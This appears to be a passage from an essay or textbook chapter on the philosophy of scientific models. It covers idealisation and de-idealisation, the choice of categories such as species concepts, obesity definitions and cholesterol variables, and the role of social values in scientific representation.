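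Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, objects that the history doesn't fit McMullin's account. Physicists were already impressed when Bohr attributed the lines to helium, and applying a model to another element doesn't remove an idealisation. McMullin regarded Arnold Sommerfeld's later addition of elliptical orbits as an obvious correction to the model, but Sommerfeld kept the circular orbits too and considered them more likely. Schindler says that Sommerfeld and Bohr were interested in ellipses because they wanted to explain the fine structure of hydrogen's light, in which lines that look single are actually several lines close together.

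These are good objections to McMullin's history of the whole research programme. They matter less for the moving nucleus, because Bohr did replace an assumption he knew to be false with a better one, and this removed most of the remaining error.

Electrons don't travel in Bohr's orbits. Quantum mechanics, which replaced his theory in the 1920s, describes electrons quite differently, but in it the energy levels of a one-electron atom are still proportional to the reduced mass. The corrected model's agreement with Fowler's measurements is therefore evidence for the parts of Bohr's model that the calculation needed and quantum mechanics kept, such as two charged particles with these masses and a fixed set of energies, but it isn't much evidence for the orbits.

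Sommerfeld's work on the fine structure shows the risk of trusting successful corrections too much. In 1916 he added the effects of relativity to the electron's elliptical orbits and derived a formula for the fine structure that physicists still use. But the modern derivation relies on the electron's spin, which Sommerfeld's model lacked. Vickers thinks realists may be able to explain Bohr's success with helium by pointing to what he got right, but almost certainly can't explain the success of Sommerfeld's formula in the same way.

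### Falsehoods about things that make no difference

Michael Strevens argues that idealisations can be useful even if they are never corrected. In his view, a model explains an event by describing the factors that made a difference to whether it happened. The model's false assumptions indicate which other factors made no difference, often by setting them to an extreme value such as zero or infinity.

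Under Boyle's law, a standard example, halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits each wall every 2L/v seconds, and its momentum changes by 2mv each time, so its average force on each wall is mv²/L. If we halve L, the molecule hits each wall twice as often and the pressure doubles.

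This derivation assumes that molecules never collide with each other. In ordinary air, a molecule travels only about 70 nanometres between collisions, so hardly any cross a small jar without hitting another. But if two identical molecules meet head-on, they swap velocities, and the second one delivers the push that the first would have delivered. Collisions in general pass momentum and energy around without changing the totals, so in a thin gas they leave the average pressure as it was. According to Strevens, assuming that there are no collisions is a way of telling students that collisions make no difference to Boyle's law. Collisions do make a large difference to other things, such as the spread of a perfume's smell, which would cross a room in a fraction of a second without them.

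Strevens's account describes what a good idealisation does, but it doesn't give us a way to check whether a particular one is good. We know that leaving out collisions is harmless here because physicists have worked out their effects. Kermack and McKendrick's constant rates could equally be taken to mean that the seasons made no difference to plague in Bombay, which is false. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, quoted in Rice's *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* (2019), proposed a test: an idealisation is harmless if correcting it wouldn't make much difference to the predicted value.

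Angela Potochnik doubts that scientists often apply such tests. She describes idealisations as "rampant" and "unchecked", and thinks that scientists put little effort into controlling how they affect results. She argues that many idealisations are permanent because nobody is trying to remove them. Scientists may keep an idealisation because it helps them represent the causes they care about, or because the problem would be too complex for people or computers to handle without it. In her view, an explanation can leave out causes that are unimportant to the pattern a research programme is studying, but has to account for all the significant ones.

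Potochnik is surely right that scientists keep many idealisations on purpose. Teachers will go on using the SIR model even if every town has a perfect survey of its contacts. But scientists can check an idealisation that they intend to keep permanently, as physicists have done with collisions in Boyle's law. Even if scientists often fail to check their idealisations, that doesn't show that they don't need to, since someone who ignores a cause because it is insignificant needs a reason to believe that it is.

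### Models that may not come apart

Rice argues that most philosophers who defend idealisation assume that we can separate a model's true parts from its false ones, and that the true parts do the work. He breaks this into three assumptions:

1. In the real system, we can separate the contributions of the factors that matter from the contributions of those that don't.
2. In the model, we can separate the contributions of the accurate parts from the contributions of the inaccurate parts.
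3. When a model succeeds, its accurate parts correspond to the factors that matter, and its inaccurate parts distort only the factors that don't.

Rice sees no clear argument for the first assumption but concentrates on the other two. Against the second, he argues that scientists often need an idealisation in order to use a mathematical technique at all. For instance, physicists derive the usual distribution of molecular speeds in a gas by assuming that the molecules don't interact and that their velocities are statistically independent. These assumptions allow them to apply the central limit theorem, according to which the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. R. A. Fisher took a similar approach to evolution, treating a population as infinitely large and its members as statistically independent. If we remove such assumptions, Rice argues, we lose the mathematics,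 and no accurate part of the model is left to do the explaining. He asks what the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, would look like without its idealisations. (P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is now the gas constant.)

The van der Waals equation is a partial answer:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, and b measures how much room they take up. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. For one mole of nitrogen at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations differ by less than 0.1%, so attraction and molecular size hardly matter there. Part of the ideal gas law is accurate, since pressure does come from molecules hitting the walls.

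Rice would have a better case with denser gas. If we squeeze the same nitrogen into a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 99.8 bar, and the measured pressure is about 100 bar. Correcting only for the size of the molecules raises the answer to 118 bar. Correcting for attraction as well lowers it to 96 bar, which is still less accurate than making no corrections. The ideal gas law does well here because the errors from ignoring size and attraction nearly cancel, so we can't attribute its accuracy to its true parts alone.

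Rice's main case against the third assumption is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. Suppose a gene has two versions, with frequencies p and q. If mating is random, the fractions of the population with two copies of the first version, one of each, and two copies of the second are:

p², 2pq and q²

In the Hardy-Weinberg model, if two alleles have frequencies p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the three genotypes have frequencies of 49%, 42% and 9%. The model assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. Rice points out that these factors make a difference in most or all real populations, so the model distorts things that matter. He adds that its mathematical framework would not apply without the assumptions of an infinite population and random mating.

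That last claim is too strong, because geneticists have a standard correction for non-random mating. They multiply the middle term by 1 − F, where F measures inbreeding. In a plant population where two-thirds of the seeds come from self-fertilisation, F settles at 0.5, and the fraction of plants with one copy of each version falls from 42% to 21%. The correction keeps the same framework, with Hardy–Weinberg as the special case where F is zero. Rice is still right that mating patterns matter a great deal in such plants. That is a reason not to use the simple model for them, but it doesn't show that the model could explain their genetics while wrongly assuming random mating.

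Causal theorists have also weakened their position, as Rice acknowledges. Weisberg's later work allows a model to distort some of the factors that matter, and Potochnik requires it to capture only the significant ones. On these views, a model can have small errors about important causes as well as large errors about unimportant ones. Rice replies that this is not enough, because many successful models drastically distort even the most important causes. The gas and gene models don't seem to be such cases, since they work best where the causes they distort have small effects. His better examples are models that give the right result but misdescribe how it comes about.

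### Universality

Biologists use optimisation models to work out which trait natural selection will favour. These models often have no timescale, and they treat offspring as perfect copies of their parents in an infinite population. No real population evolves this way, but Rice argues that the models can still explain because of universality. Physicists put very different systems, such as fluids and magnets, in the same universality class if they behave alike on a large scale, and Rice extends the term to any systems that do this. If a model belongs to the same class as its target, it can show how one feature depends on another, even if the dependence arises quite differently in the model and the target.

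One of Rice's examples is that many species have about as many males as females. Fisher's explanation starts from the fact that every animal has one father and one mother. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 400 young. The average male then has 20 offspring and the average female has 5, so parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until the sexes are equally common. The explanation works for species with very different bodies, lifespans and genetics, so a biologist can leave those details out or get them wrong.

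Rice adds that scientists can rely on universality without knowing why it occurs. Physicists can use renormalisation to explain it in fluids and magnets near their critical points, but in many other cases nobody has explained it or worked out exactly which systems belong to the universality class.

Rice defines a universality class as the systems that show the pattern of dependence a scientist is interested in, which makes it hard to know when we can use the model. To know that a real system belongs to the class, we must already know that it shows the pattern, so membership gives us no further reason to trust the model. Scientists could instead infer membership from partial evidence. The Ising model also describes fluids, if "up" and "down" stand for filled and empty cells. At the critical temperature, the difference between a fluid's pressure and its critical pressure is proportional to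 the difference between its density and its critical density, raised to the power δ. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) reports that older theories put δ at 3, a 1964 calculation from the Ising model gave about 5.2, and experiments suggested about 4.2. Better calculations and measurements have since brought both to around 4.8. This agreement gives physicists some reason to expect the model to be right about other critical behaviour too.

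But physicists also know why the agreement holds, and their explanation brings back much of what Rice wanted to avoid. As Rice himself says, renormalisation separates the details that affect critical behaviour from those that don't. The number of dimensions does affect it. On a flat grid, the Ising model gives a δ of 15, so a physicist who wants to describe fluid in a flask has to use a three-dimensional grid, even though the model can still be wrong about the molecules.

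The same is true of the sex ratio. In some parasitic wasps, brothers mate mostly with their sisters, so a mother gains little from extra sons, who would only compete with each other, and she produces mostly daughters. A biologist applying Fisher's argument to a new species therefore needs to know whether males compete for mates across the whole population. Universality explains why a model can be wrong about so much, but we still have to find out which features it needs to get right.

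### Why idealisations are hard to reverse

Knuuttila and Morgan argue that modelling rarely works the way McMullin's account may suggest, with scientists starting from the whole complicated world and removing details they can later put back. Scientists often begin with something simple, such as a few concepts or a piece of mathematics from another field, so they have no list of removed details to restore. Knuuttila and Morgan divide the work of making a model less idealised into four processes, and take most of their examples from economics.

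"Recomposing" means adding causes that the model left out. The causes may depend on each other, so adding one can change how the others should appear in the model. Small omissions also add up. If an economist ignores ten factors that would each raise a cost by 2%, the true cost is about 22% higher than the estimate.

A model needs to be reformulated when its parts depend on each other mathematically. Economists have a model of saving with two generations, workers who save and retired people who spend their savings. Adding children would make it more realistic but also harder to solve. Some models could stop working altogether if an economist removed an assumption that connects their parts.

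An economist who wants to apply an abstract concept also has to give it specific content, which Knuuttila and Morgan call "concretizing". "Utility", for example, is the value people get from what they consume. To compare medical treatments, health economists turned it into quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and death as 0. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 then count as 7, which is better than six years of full health. This calculation assumes that an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9, which is debatable. The economists couldn't have found the scale by reversing a simplification, because the original concept had no scale.

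The last process, "situating", means fitting a model to a particular place or use. In field experiments on reducing poverty, researchers often adapt a general model of behaviour to one site. The adapted version may fail at another site, and the researchers have to make it more general again before adapting it to the new one.

An assumption may be harder to reverse than it looks. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described people with perfect knowledge of the present and future. He later remarked that such a person was really a slot machine, with no intelligence, since someone who knows everything has nothing to work out. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that a realistic version would need the ability to reason, which is much harder to add than uncertainty about some things.

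Bohr's correction for the motion of the nucleus was unusually easy because the model already contained a nucleus, physicists knew its mass, and Newton's mechanics provided the correction. Knuuttila and Morgan give good reasons not to expect corrections this easy in economics. Their argument gives less support to the claim that scientists can't check idealisations, because checking one doesn't require reversing it completely.

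### Three ways to check an idealisation

Luo and Chua accept that nobody can restore everything a model leaves out, because nobody has a complete description of the world to compare it with. They argue that scientists can justify an idealised model by showing that it is close enough, for their purposes, to something more realistic, which can itself be idealised. They make the same reply to Potochnik, whom they read as attacking the demand that scientists show every omitted factor to be unimportant.

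One way to check a model is to vary a quantity that it sets to an unrealistic value, which Luo and Chua call intra-model de-idealisation. The ideal gas law sets a and b to zero, while the van der Waals equation gives them nonzero values. The two equations agree closely when the gas is thin, so a chemist can safely use the simpler one there. For the mole of nitrogen in a tenth of a litre, the ideal gas law gives 249 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 270. Measurements give about 280, so the van der Waals figure is closer but still too low.

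Scientists can't always find a quantity to vary. The simplest model of a black hole assumes perfect spherical symmetry and has a singularity at its centre, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. For a long time, many physicists suspected that the singularity was a product of the symmetry, since matter that falls inwards perfectly evenly all arrives at one point. Physicists can't simply add irregularities and solve Einstein's equations again, because the equations are too complicated.

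Roger Penrose got around this in 1965 by using different mathematics, an example of what Luo and Chua call inter-model de-idealisation. Penrose, and later Stephen Hawking, proved without assuming any symmetry that singularities occur if some general conditions hold. One condition is that energy is never negative. Another is that there is a trapped surface, from which even light aimed outwards is pulled inwards. Physicists then had to work out whether trapped surfaces could form, and in 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed that they can under quite general conditions.

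The theorems resolve the worry about symmetry, but they use a different definition of a singularity. In the older model, a singularity is a place where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. In the theorems, it is a path through space and time that ends after a finite length. Luo and Chua say the two concepts are "more or less" continuous, but grant that neither always implies the other. Both approaches also rely on Einstein's theory, so their agreement can't show whether singularities would survive in a better theory of gravity.

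Luo and Chua's third check, measurement de-idealisation, compares a model's predictions with observations as scientists refine the model. The Moon's orbit is an oval whose long axis turns full circle in about nine years. In the 1740s, the first calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law, but he then included smaller terms that earlier work had ignored, and these accounted for the missing half. The astronomer John Herschel later called the result "a most cogent argument" in favour of Newton's theory.

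Clairaut corrected an approximation in the calculation rather than a false assumption about the Moon, so this isn't de-idealisation in the usual sense. Luo and Chua acknowledge this, and say that people with a stricter definition can call it another way of justifying a model. The justification is good in this case because the missing terms followed from Newton's law, and Clairaut didn't choose them to fit the Moon's observed motion.

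McMullin was suspicious of corrections supported only by their agreement with observations. Luo and Chua reply that it is hard for a model to keep improving across many kinds of measurement, and that the Bohr–Sommerfeld model eventually failed to do so. This justifies relying on a model's predictions in conditions like those where scientists have tested it. It gives less reason to believe the model's account of what is happening, since Sommerfeld's formula agreed with measurements for years before physicists learned about spin. A single good fit, such as Kermack and McKendrick's for Bombay, is weak evidence by Luo and Chua's standard.

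## Choosing categories, variables and level of detail

Someone has to choose what to measure or count before anyone can check a model against observations or another model, and that choice can determine the answer even when everyone agrees on all the evidence.

Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, illustrates this with a biologist who has to find out whether the San Diego Zoo has two species of tiger. Suppose it keeps Bengal and Sumatran tigers. Under the biological species concept, which Ernst Mayr made influential, two populations belong to the same species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes. Bengal and Sumatran tigers can, so the zoo has one species. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest distinguishable cluster of organisms with a shared pattern of ancestry and descent. Bengal and Sumatran tigers form separate clusters,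 so the zoo has two species.

Two biologists could agree about the tigers' stripes, genes and cubs and still disagree about how many species are in the zoo, and more observation wouldn't settle it. Their choice of species concept is a matter of ideology in Quine's sense. But "there are two species in the zoo" has variables that stand for species, so the choice of concept also changes what the biologist says exists.

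### How many kinds of bird there are

Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, estimated how many bird species ornithologists would recognise if they used the phylogenetic concept throughout. They drew 200 species at random from a list of 9,159 biological species and examined museum specimens of each. They counted birds from different regions as separate phylogenetic species if the birds differed in a clear-cut way, such as in plumage pattern, and ignored differences of degree, such as a slightly darker shade. Of the 200, 59% remained a single species and the rest split into two or more, in one case 11. The average was 1.97 phylogenetic species per biological species. Applying that average to the whole list gives about 18,000 species, with a 95% confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470.

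The interval reflects the uncertainty from random sampling but not differences between the people who judged the species. Three of the researchers each judged a third of the sample, and their averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48. Used separately, these averages would imply totals of about 15,200, 16,200 and 22,700. Barrowclough and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the averages and concluded that ornithologists would apply the concept fairly consistently. This is weak evidence of consistency, because each person judged fewer than 70 species and no two people judged the same ones.

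They also collected published studies of mitochondrial DNA from 437 species and found an average of 2.4 separate lineages in each. This figure may be too high, since researchers tend to study species they already suspect of varying. Barrowclough and colleagues conclude that the usual lists miss about half of the world's bird species, and they describe the larger number as a gain in accuracy. The DNA is good evidence that the lineages exist. But someone who prefers the biological concept can accept all the lineages and still classify those in each listed species as populations of that species, so the DNA can't show which count is right.

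The choice of unit may also affect research that uses the counts. An earlier study by Weir and Schluter, based mostly on standard species, found that birds in the Americas form new species and die out faster at higher latitudes. Barrowclough and colleagues plotted the genetic distance between 260 pairs of closely related lineages, whatever their official rank, and found no trend with latitude. But they also changed the method, and they say it is unclear why the results differ.

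Ornithologists who use the same species concept can still disagree about which birds form a species. *Measuring and explaining disagreement in bird taxonomy* (Conix, Cuypers and Pence, 2024) compared the four main world lists then in use. The three that used the biological species concept contained 10,038, 10,569 and 10,999 species. The four lists differed on 38% of the groups that at least one of them treated as a species. One list treated the barn owl and its closest relatives as a single species, while the others divided them into two, three and four. All four included a species called *Tyto alba*, but each used the name for a different set of birds, so anyone who combined data under that name could be mixing data on different groups.

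Conix and colleagues also tested whether more research brings agreement. They measured research by the number of web pages, scientific papers and recorded sightings for each bird. The lists disagreed less about whether a group was a species or a subspecies when biologists had studied it more, but disagreement about where one group ends and the next begins was no lower. Conix and colleagues allow that some conflicts come from oversights or slow updates, but their result suggests that more data won't remove all of them.

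Most of the organisations behind these lists have since worked together on a single one. AviList (2025) recognises 11,131 species and settled more than 1,000 conflicts between the older lists, two of which are no longer revised independently. It uses the biological species concept. Under its terms of reference (AviList, 2026), a committee reviews the evidence and decides each case by majority vote. When the concept leaves a case open, a vote can't establish which answer is correct, but it gives conservationists and customs officers one list to work from. AviList describes its classification as "not prescriptive", so biologists can go on proposing others.

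Birdfolio's *American Egret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Ornithological Society split the great egret into an American and an Old World species, mainly because of differences in voice, breeding colours and plumes. AviList is keeping them as one species until taxonomists sort out the Old World egrets. The populations live mostly on different continents, and as *Morphometric and genetic evidence for four species of gentoo penguin* points out, biologists often can't test whether populations would interbreed in the wild when their ranges don't overlap. They have to infer it from evidence such as calls and plumage. A birdwatcher who has seen great egrets in Florida and France has seen two species according to the Society's list, but only one according to AviList.

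### A new definition of obesity

Another of Ludwig's examples is the statement that 35.9% of adults in the United States are obese. Doctors have usually counted adults as obese if their body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is at least 30. In January 2025, a commission of *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed a different definition, because BMI doesn't distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is. Doctors would confirm a high BMI by measuring body fat directly or by finding that at least one of three measures is too high: waist circumference, waist-to-hip ratio or waist-to-height ratio. They could skip this step for a BMI above 40. They would also diagnose obesity in anyone with two of the three waist measures above the limit, whatever the person's BMI.

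For example, a man who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 85 kg has a BMI of 27.8, so he is not obese by the old definition. If his waist is 104 cm, he is obese by the new one, because his waist is above the 102 cm limit for men and more than half his height.

Lindsay Fourman and colleagues applied both definitions to about 300,000 Americans who had volunteered for the All of Us health research programme. They reported in 2025 that about 43% had obesity under the old definition and about 69% under the new one. The increase came from people with a BMI below 30. Volunteers may not be typical of the whole country, but this matters less for the comparison because the researchers classified the same people twice.

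The commission also separated clinical obesity, which already harms a person's organs or daily life, from preclinical obesity, which doesn't. About half of the people who met the new definition had the clinical kind. A health department would therefore report a lower rate than under the old definition if it counted only clinical obesity, and a much higher rate if it counted both kinds.

Evidence can help people choose between the definitions. If people with large waists and moderate BMIs get diabetes more often than slimmer people, doctors have a reason to use a category that includes them. But risk rises gradually with waist size, so the evidence is unlikely to show that 102 cm is the right limit.

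### Variables that mix several causes

Scientists often choose a variable because they want to know what would happen if somebody changed it. In a hypothetical example from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004), researchers find that people with high total cholesterol have more heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. They don't know that the total combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it. Diets that lower the total by the same amount can change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with these diets give conflicting results.

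Suppose that each extra unit of LDL raises a person's risk of a heart attack by 0.2 percentage points, and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.3. "Raise total cholesterol by 10" could then mean any of the following:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +2 |
| +6 | +4 | +10 | 0 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | −3 |

Raising the total by 10 has no single effect on the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a change an ambiguous manipulation.

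In Spirtes and Scheines's example, LDL and HDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if one is high and the other low. In that case, the probability of heart disease is 80% if LDL is the high one and 10% if HDL is. With the frequencies they assume, 48% of the population has heart disease, as do 61% of the people whose total is medium. A drug that brought everybody's total to medium could raise the rate to 80% or lower it to 10%, depending on how it worked. Spirtes and Scheines note that a randomised trial of one such drug would show one of these results, and researchers could not tell from the trial that another drug with the same effect on the total might do the opposite.

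Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion about causes. In the example, HDL causes one further disease and LDL causes another. These two diseases are unrelated to each other, but both are associated with total cholesterol. Statisticians would normally infer from this pattern that changing the total would affect neither disease, because if the total caused one, that disease should be associated with the other. Yet a drug that raised the total by raising HDL would increase the probability of the first disease from 20% to 90%. The inference fails because it assumes there is only one way to change the total.

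A mixed variable can still be good enough for some purposes. If the probability of heart disease were 30% for everyone with a medium total, whichever kind of cholesterol was high, researchers could safely use the total to predict a drug's effect on heart disease, but not on the disease that HDL causes.

Splitting a variable may not be enough either. Several drugs that raise HDL have failed to prevent heart attacks, so many researchers now doubt that raising HDL protects people. HDL may only be a sign of something else that protects them, or the term may cover several things with different effects.

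James Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016). They include these:

- It should be possible, at least in principle, to change the variable by intervening on it.
- Setting it to a given value should have a definite effect on the other variables, however someone does it.
- It should be possible to set each variable in the model independently of the others.
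- The relationships between the variables should be stable, so that they still hold when background conditions change.

Total cholesterol fails the requirement of a definite effect in Spirtes and Scheines's first example but meets it for heart disease in the second. A model that included LDL, HDL and total cholesterol as three separate causes would break the requirement of independence, because raising both LDL and HDL also raises their sum. Woodward intends the criteria for people who want to find causes. A doctor who only wants to know which patients to examine more closely could use total cholesterol if it predicts heart disease well enough, even if changing it has no definite effect.

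### One group or two

The SIR model of an epidemic represents everyone's contacts by a single average. To see what this averaging does, we can divide a town into two equal halves, quiet people with an activity of 0.5 and busy people with an activity of 1.5, so that the average is still 1. Contacts are in proportion to activity, so a quarter of everyone's contacts are with quiet people and three-quarters are with busy people.

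Suppose that early in the outbreak a quiet patient infects one other person and a busy patient infects three. Three-quarters of the early patients are busy, so the average is ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1, which gives an R0 of 2.5. As the epidemic continues, let q be the fraction of quiet people who are still susceptible and b the fraction of busy people. The average number of new infections per case is then:

R = ¼ × 1 × q + ¾ × 3 × b = 0.25q + 2.25b

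Each term multiplies the share of contacts with a group by the number of people someone in that group would infect and by the fraction of the group that can still catch the disease.

Random vaccination lowers q and b equally, so doctors still have to reach 60% of the town, as in the simple model.

Infection doesn't immunise people at random, because busy people face three times the risk. If a fraction x of the quiet people have escaped infection, only x³ of the busy people have. (For example, when 90% of quiet people have escaped, about 73% of busy people have.) Infections therefore stop growing when:

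0.25x + 2.25x³ = 1

The solution is x ≈ 0.715. At that point 28.5% of the quiet people and 63.5% of the busy people have caught the disease, or 46% of the town. If random vaccination had immunised 46% of the town instead, R would be 1.35 and the epidemic would still be growing. The two-group model also predicts a smaller unchecked epidemic, in which 74% of people eventually catch the disease instead of 89%.

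An epidemiologist can't use early case counts to choose between the two models, because both have an R0 of 2.5 and predict the same early growth if patients recover at the same rate in each. If she fits the simple model to those counts, she will conclude that infections peak at 60%, but that figure depends as much on putting everyone in one group as on the data.

A model that treats the town as one group can't represent some policies, such as vaccinating only busy people. Under that policy, doctors would need to vaccinate two-thirds of busy people, a third of the town, to bring R down to 1.

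Britton, Ball and Trapman made a similar calculation in 2020 with three levels of activity. Half of their population had average activity, a quarter had half as much and a quarter had twice as much. For an R0 of 2.5, infections stopped growing once about 46% of people had been infected, and adding differences between age groups lowered this to 43%. They offered these numbers to illustrate the effect, not as an estimate for Covid-19. One reason for caution is that the calculation assumes each person's activity stays the same. If less active people become more active, for example by changing jobs, they add susceptible people to the most active group, and the epidemic can grow again.

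Adding groups doesn't always make a model better. If the two activity levels were 0.9 and 1.1, infections would stop growing at about 59%, so the distinction would add almost nothing. Dividing people by eye colour would change nothing unless eye colour was connected with how people mix or how easily they catch the disease. Each division also needs data. A model with ten age groups has 100 contact rates within and between groups, and errors in these could do more harm than using an average. The right level of detail also depends on the question, since one group is enough to find the threshold for random vaccination but not the threshold for immunity from infection.

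### One right set of categories, or several

If the best categories depend on the question, there may be no single correct way to divide the world. Philosophers discuss this as a problem about natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature and that people didn't simply make up.

Theodore Sider argues in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) that the world has a structure of its own, which our concepts can match or fail to match. In his example, a universe is red on one side and blue on the other, but its people divide it along a diagonal. They have one word for everything on one side of the diagonal and another for everything on the other. Everything they say may be true, but they seem to be missing something about how their universe is arranged. If every division were as good as any other, it would be hard to explain what they were missing.

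Sider also builds on Quine, arguing that if a theory's success is a reason to believe in the things it requires, it is also a reason to think its concepts fit the world. Physicists can predict how particles will behave by describing their mass and charge, but not by sorting them by the day of the week on which they were detected. This is a strong argument that some categories are better than others, but it doesn't show that there is only one best set for every subject. Ludwig notes that philosophers who believe in a single correct set usually limit the claim to fundamental science, leaving out biology and psychology.

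Philip Kitcher defended pluralism about species in 1984, and his best argument is that different concepts explain different things. The biological concept helped explain why malaria was common in some parts of Europe but not others. Entomologists discovered that mosquitoes which looked nearly alike belonged to separate species that didn't interbreed, and only some of these species spread the disease readily. A concept based on appearance would have grouped them together. But the biological concept is no use for organisms that reproduce without sex, since they don't interbreed. Ludwig mentions Kitcher's example of such organisms on a coral reef, which biologists studying their interactions do better to group by ecological role.

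It is hard to see what discovery would settle the question about the tigers. They can interbreed and they also form two distinct lineages, and a biologist who knew everything about them would still find both patterns. A defender of one correct set of categories could reply that biologists haven't found the right species concept yet, which might be true in some cases.

Pluralists don't have to say that categories are arbitrary. Ludwig contrasts the choice between the words "snow" and "Schnee", which is a matter of convention, with the choice between species concepts, where research can show that one explains far more than another. Categories can also be wrong for a given question. For example, total cholesterol is the wrong variable for predicting whether a drug will prevent heart disease if the two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects on the disease.

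Kitcher's position seems better for biology and medicine, and it is compatible with Sider's view of physics. But pluralism doesn't imply that facts about tigers depend on what biologists choose. Ludwig writes that the truth of "there are two tiger species in the zoo" depends on the choice of species concept. That is correct, but only because the sentence means something different under each concept. Biologists can avoid the ambiguity by saying that the zoo has two distinct lineages of tiger that can interbreed, which is true whichever concept they prefer.

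This solution doesn't help someone who has to act on a count. A law that protects endangered species applies to whatever officials recognise as a species, so they have to choose a list. Ludwig argues that such choices often depend on social values as well as on what scientists want to explain.

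## Values in decisions about what to represent

The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered fish that lives only in a short stretch of the lower Alabama River. Recognising it as a separate species would put it on the US list of endangered species, and an industrial group along the river strongly opposed this. Ludwig describes a long scientific, political and legal struggle over the fish, which lasted until a lawsuit led to its protection in 2000.

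Conservationists and factory owners can both have reasons to want a particular answer to such a question, but those reasons are not evidence about the fish. According to the value-free ideal, scientists should keep such reasons out of their conclusions. Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, takes the usual definition from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who rejects the ideal. On that definition, scientists should keep social and ethical values out of how they evaluate and accept results, as far as humanly possible. They can still prefer a theory because it is accurate or simple, which philosophers call epistemic values because they help people find out what is true. The ideal also allows social values to influence which projects scientists take on and how people use the findings.

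### Ludwig's argument

Ludwig argues that the ideal fails because scientists have to choose categories:

1. Whether many scientific statements are true depends on which categories scientists choose.
2. That choice often depends on values other than the search for truth.
3. So whether these statements are true often depends on such values.
4. If it does, scientists can't always assess the statements free of those values, and we should reject the value-free ideal.

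Cases like the tigers and the definitions of obesity support the first premise. It requires only that no single set of categories is best for every purpose in biology, medicine or psychology.

Ludwig supports the second premise in two ways. First, social concerns influence what scientists want to explain. The biological species concept's success with malaria, for example, impresses us partly because we care about human disease. Second, social concerns can count directly against a category. The education researcher Brian Donovan had some students read textbook passages that described sickle cell anaemia as common among people of African descent, and others read passages that mentioned only its link with malaria. The results suggest that racial wording can make students agree more strongly that races differ in academic ability because of genetics, even though the passages didn't mention ability.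 A textbook writer could reasonably avoid racial categories for this reason, however well they predict disease.

The third step is ambiguous, because values can influence what a biologist means by "there are two species" without influencing whether the resulting claim is true. Similarly, sailors use nautical miles because they are convenient for navigation, but that convenience doesn't affect how far away the harbour is.

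Ludwig accepts that scientists can often deal with this by stating their results relative to the categories they used, as biologists can with the tigers, but argues from research on domestic violence that this doesn't always work. Earlier studies concentrated on white, middle-class, heterosexual families. A definition that assumes a male attacker and a female victim excludes same-sex couples, and researchers who want to include them have to collect different data. Ludwig adds that nobody could report results for every possible definition, because there are too many and each relies on further terms, such as "intimate partner", that people can also define in different ways.

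The number of possible definitions only slightly weakens the reply, because researchers need to state only the one they used. The point about data is a much stronger objection. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people asks only about physical violence, and 60 people report it. If the survey had also asked about threats and control over money, another 90 might have reported those. The researchers can truthfully say that 6% of people experienced physical violence. But they can't later convert this into the 15% that fits the broader definition, as they could convert nautical miles into kilometres, because they didn't ask the other questions. Values therefore influence which facts are available, which is serious for anyone whose experiences the survey missed. This doesn't imply that checking the 6% figure requires social values.

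### Decisions that are neither true nor false

Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, give values a large role in science without claiming that truth depends on them. They distinguish endorsing a fact from making a representational decision, which is a decision about what to include in a representation or how to represent it. Deciding to test a drug against a placebo may lead to a useless test, but it can't be wrong about the world in the way that endorsing the claim that the drug works better than a placebo can. In their view, a representational decision is adequate or inadequate for a purpose, not true or false.

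Harvard and Winsberg analyse the risks with terms from engineering. Riding a motorcycle is a hazard, crashing is a hazardous event, and an injury is the harm. For someone who endorses a claim, the hazardous event is that the claim is false. They call this inductive risk, following Carl Hempel, whose example was calling a lump of sugar soluble without having put it in water. For someone who makes a representational decision, the hazardous event is that the decision is inadequate for their own purpose or somebody else's. Harvard and Winsberg call this representational risk.

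One of their examples is the choice of what to compare a drug with in a clinical trial. If researchers compare adalimumab with methotrexate, two drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, the trial won't show how well sulfasalazine works. Now suppose that a new drug helps 50% of patients, the usual treatment helps 60% and a placebo helps 30%. A trial against the placebo would correctly show that the new drug works, which might be all a regulator wants to know. But a doctor choosing between the two drugs would not learn which is better, so some patients may get the worse one even though nobody has endorsed a falsehood.

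The distinction is less obvious for the numbers in a model, because some of them have true values. Harvard and Winsberg reply that modellers choose even a true value because it is adequate, and that sometimes only a false value is adequate. For example, climate modellers set some of the numbers for cloud formation to compensate for energy that their models lose at the top of the atmosphere. Other numbers have no true value. A model may use a single speed for falling ice crystals, but real crystals fall at many speeds.

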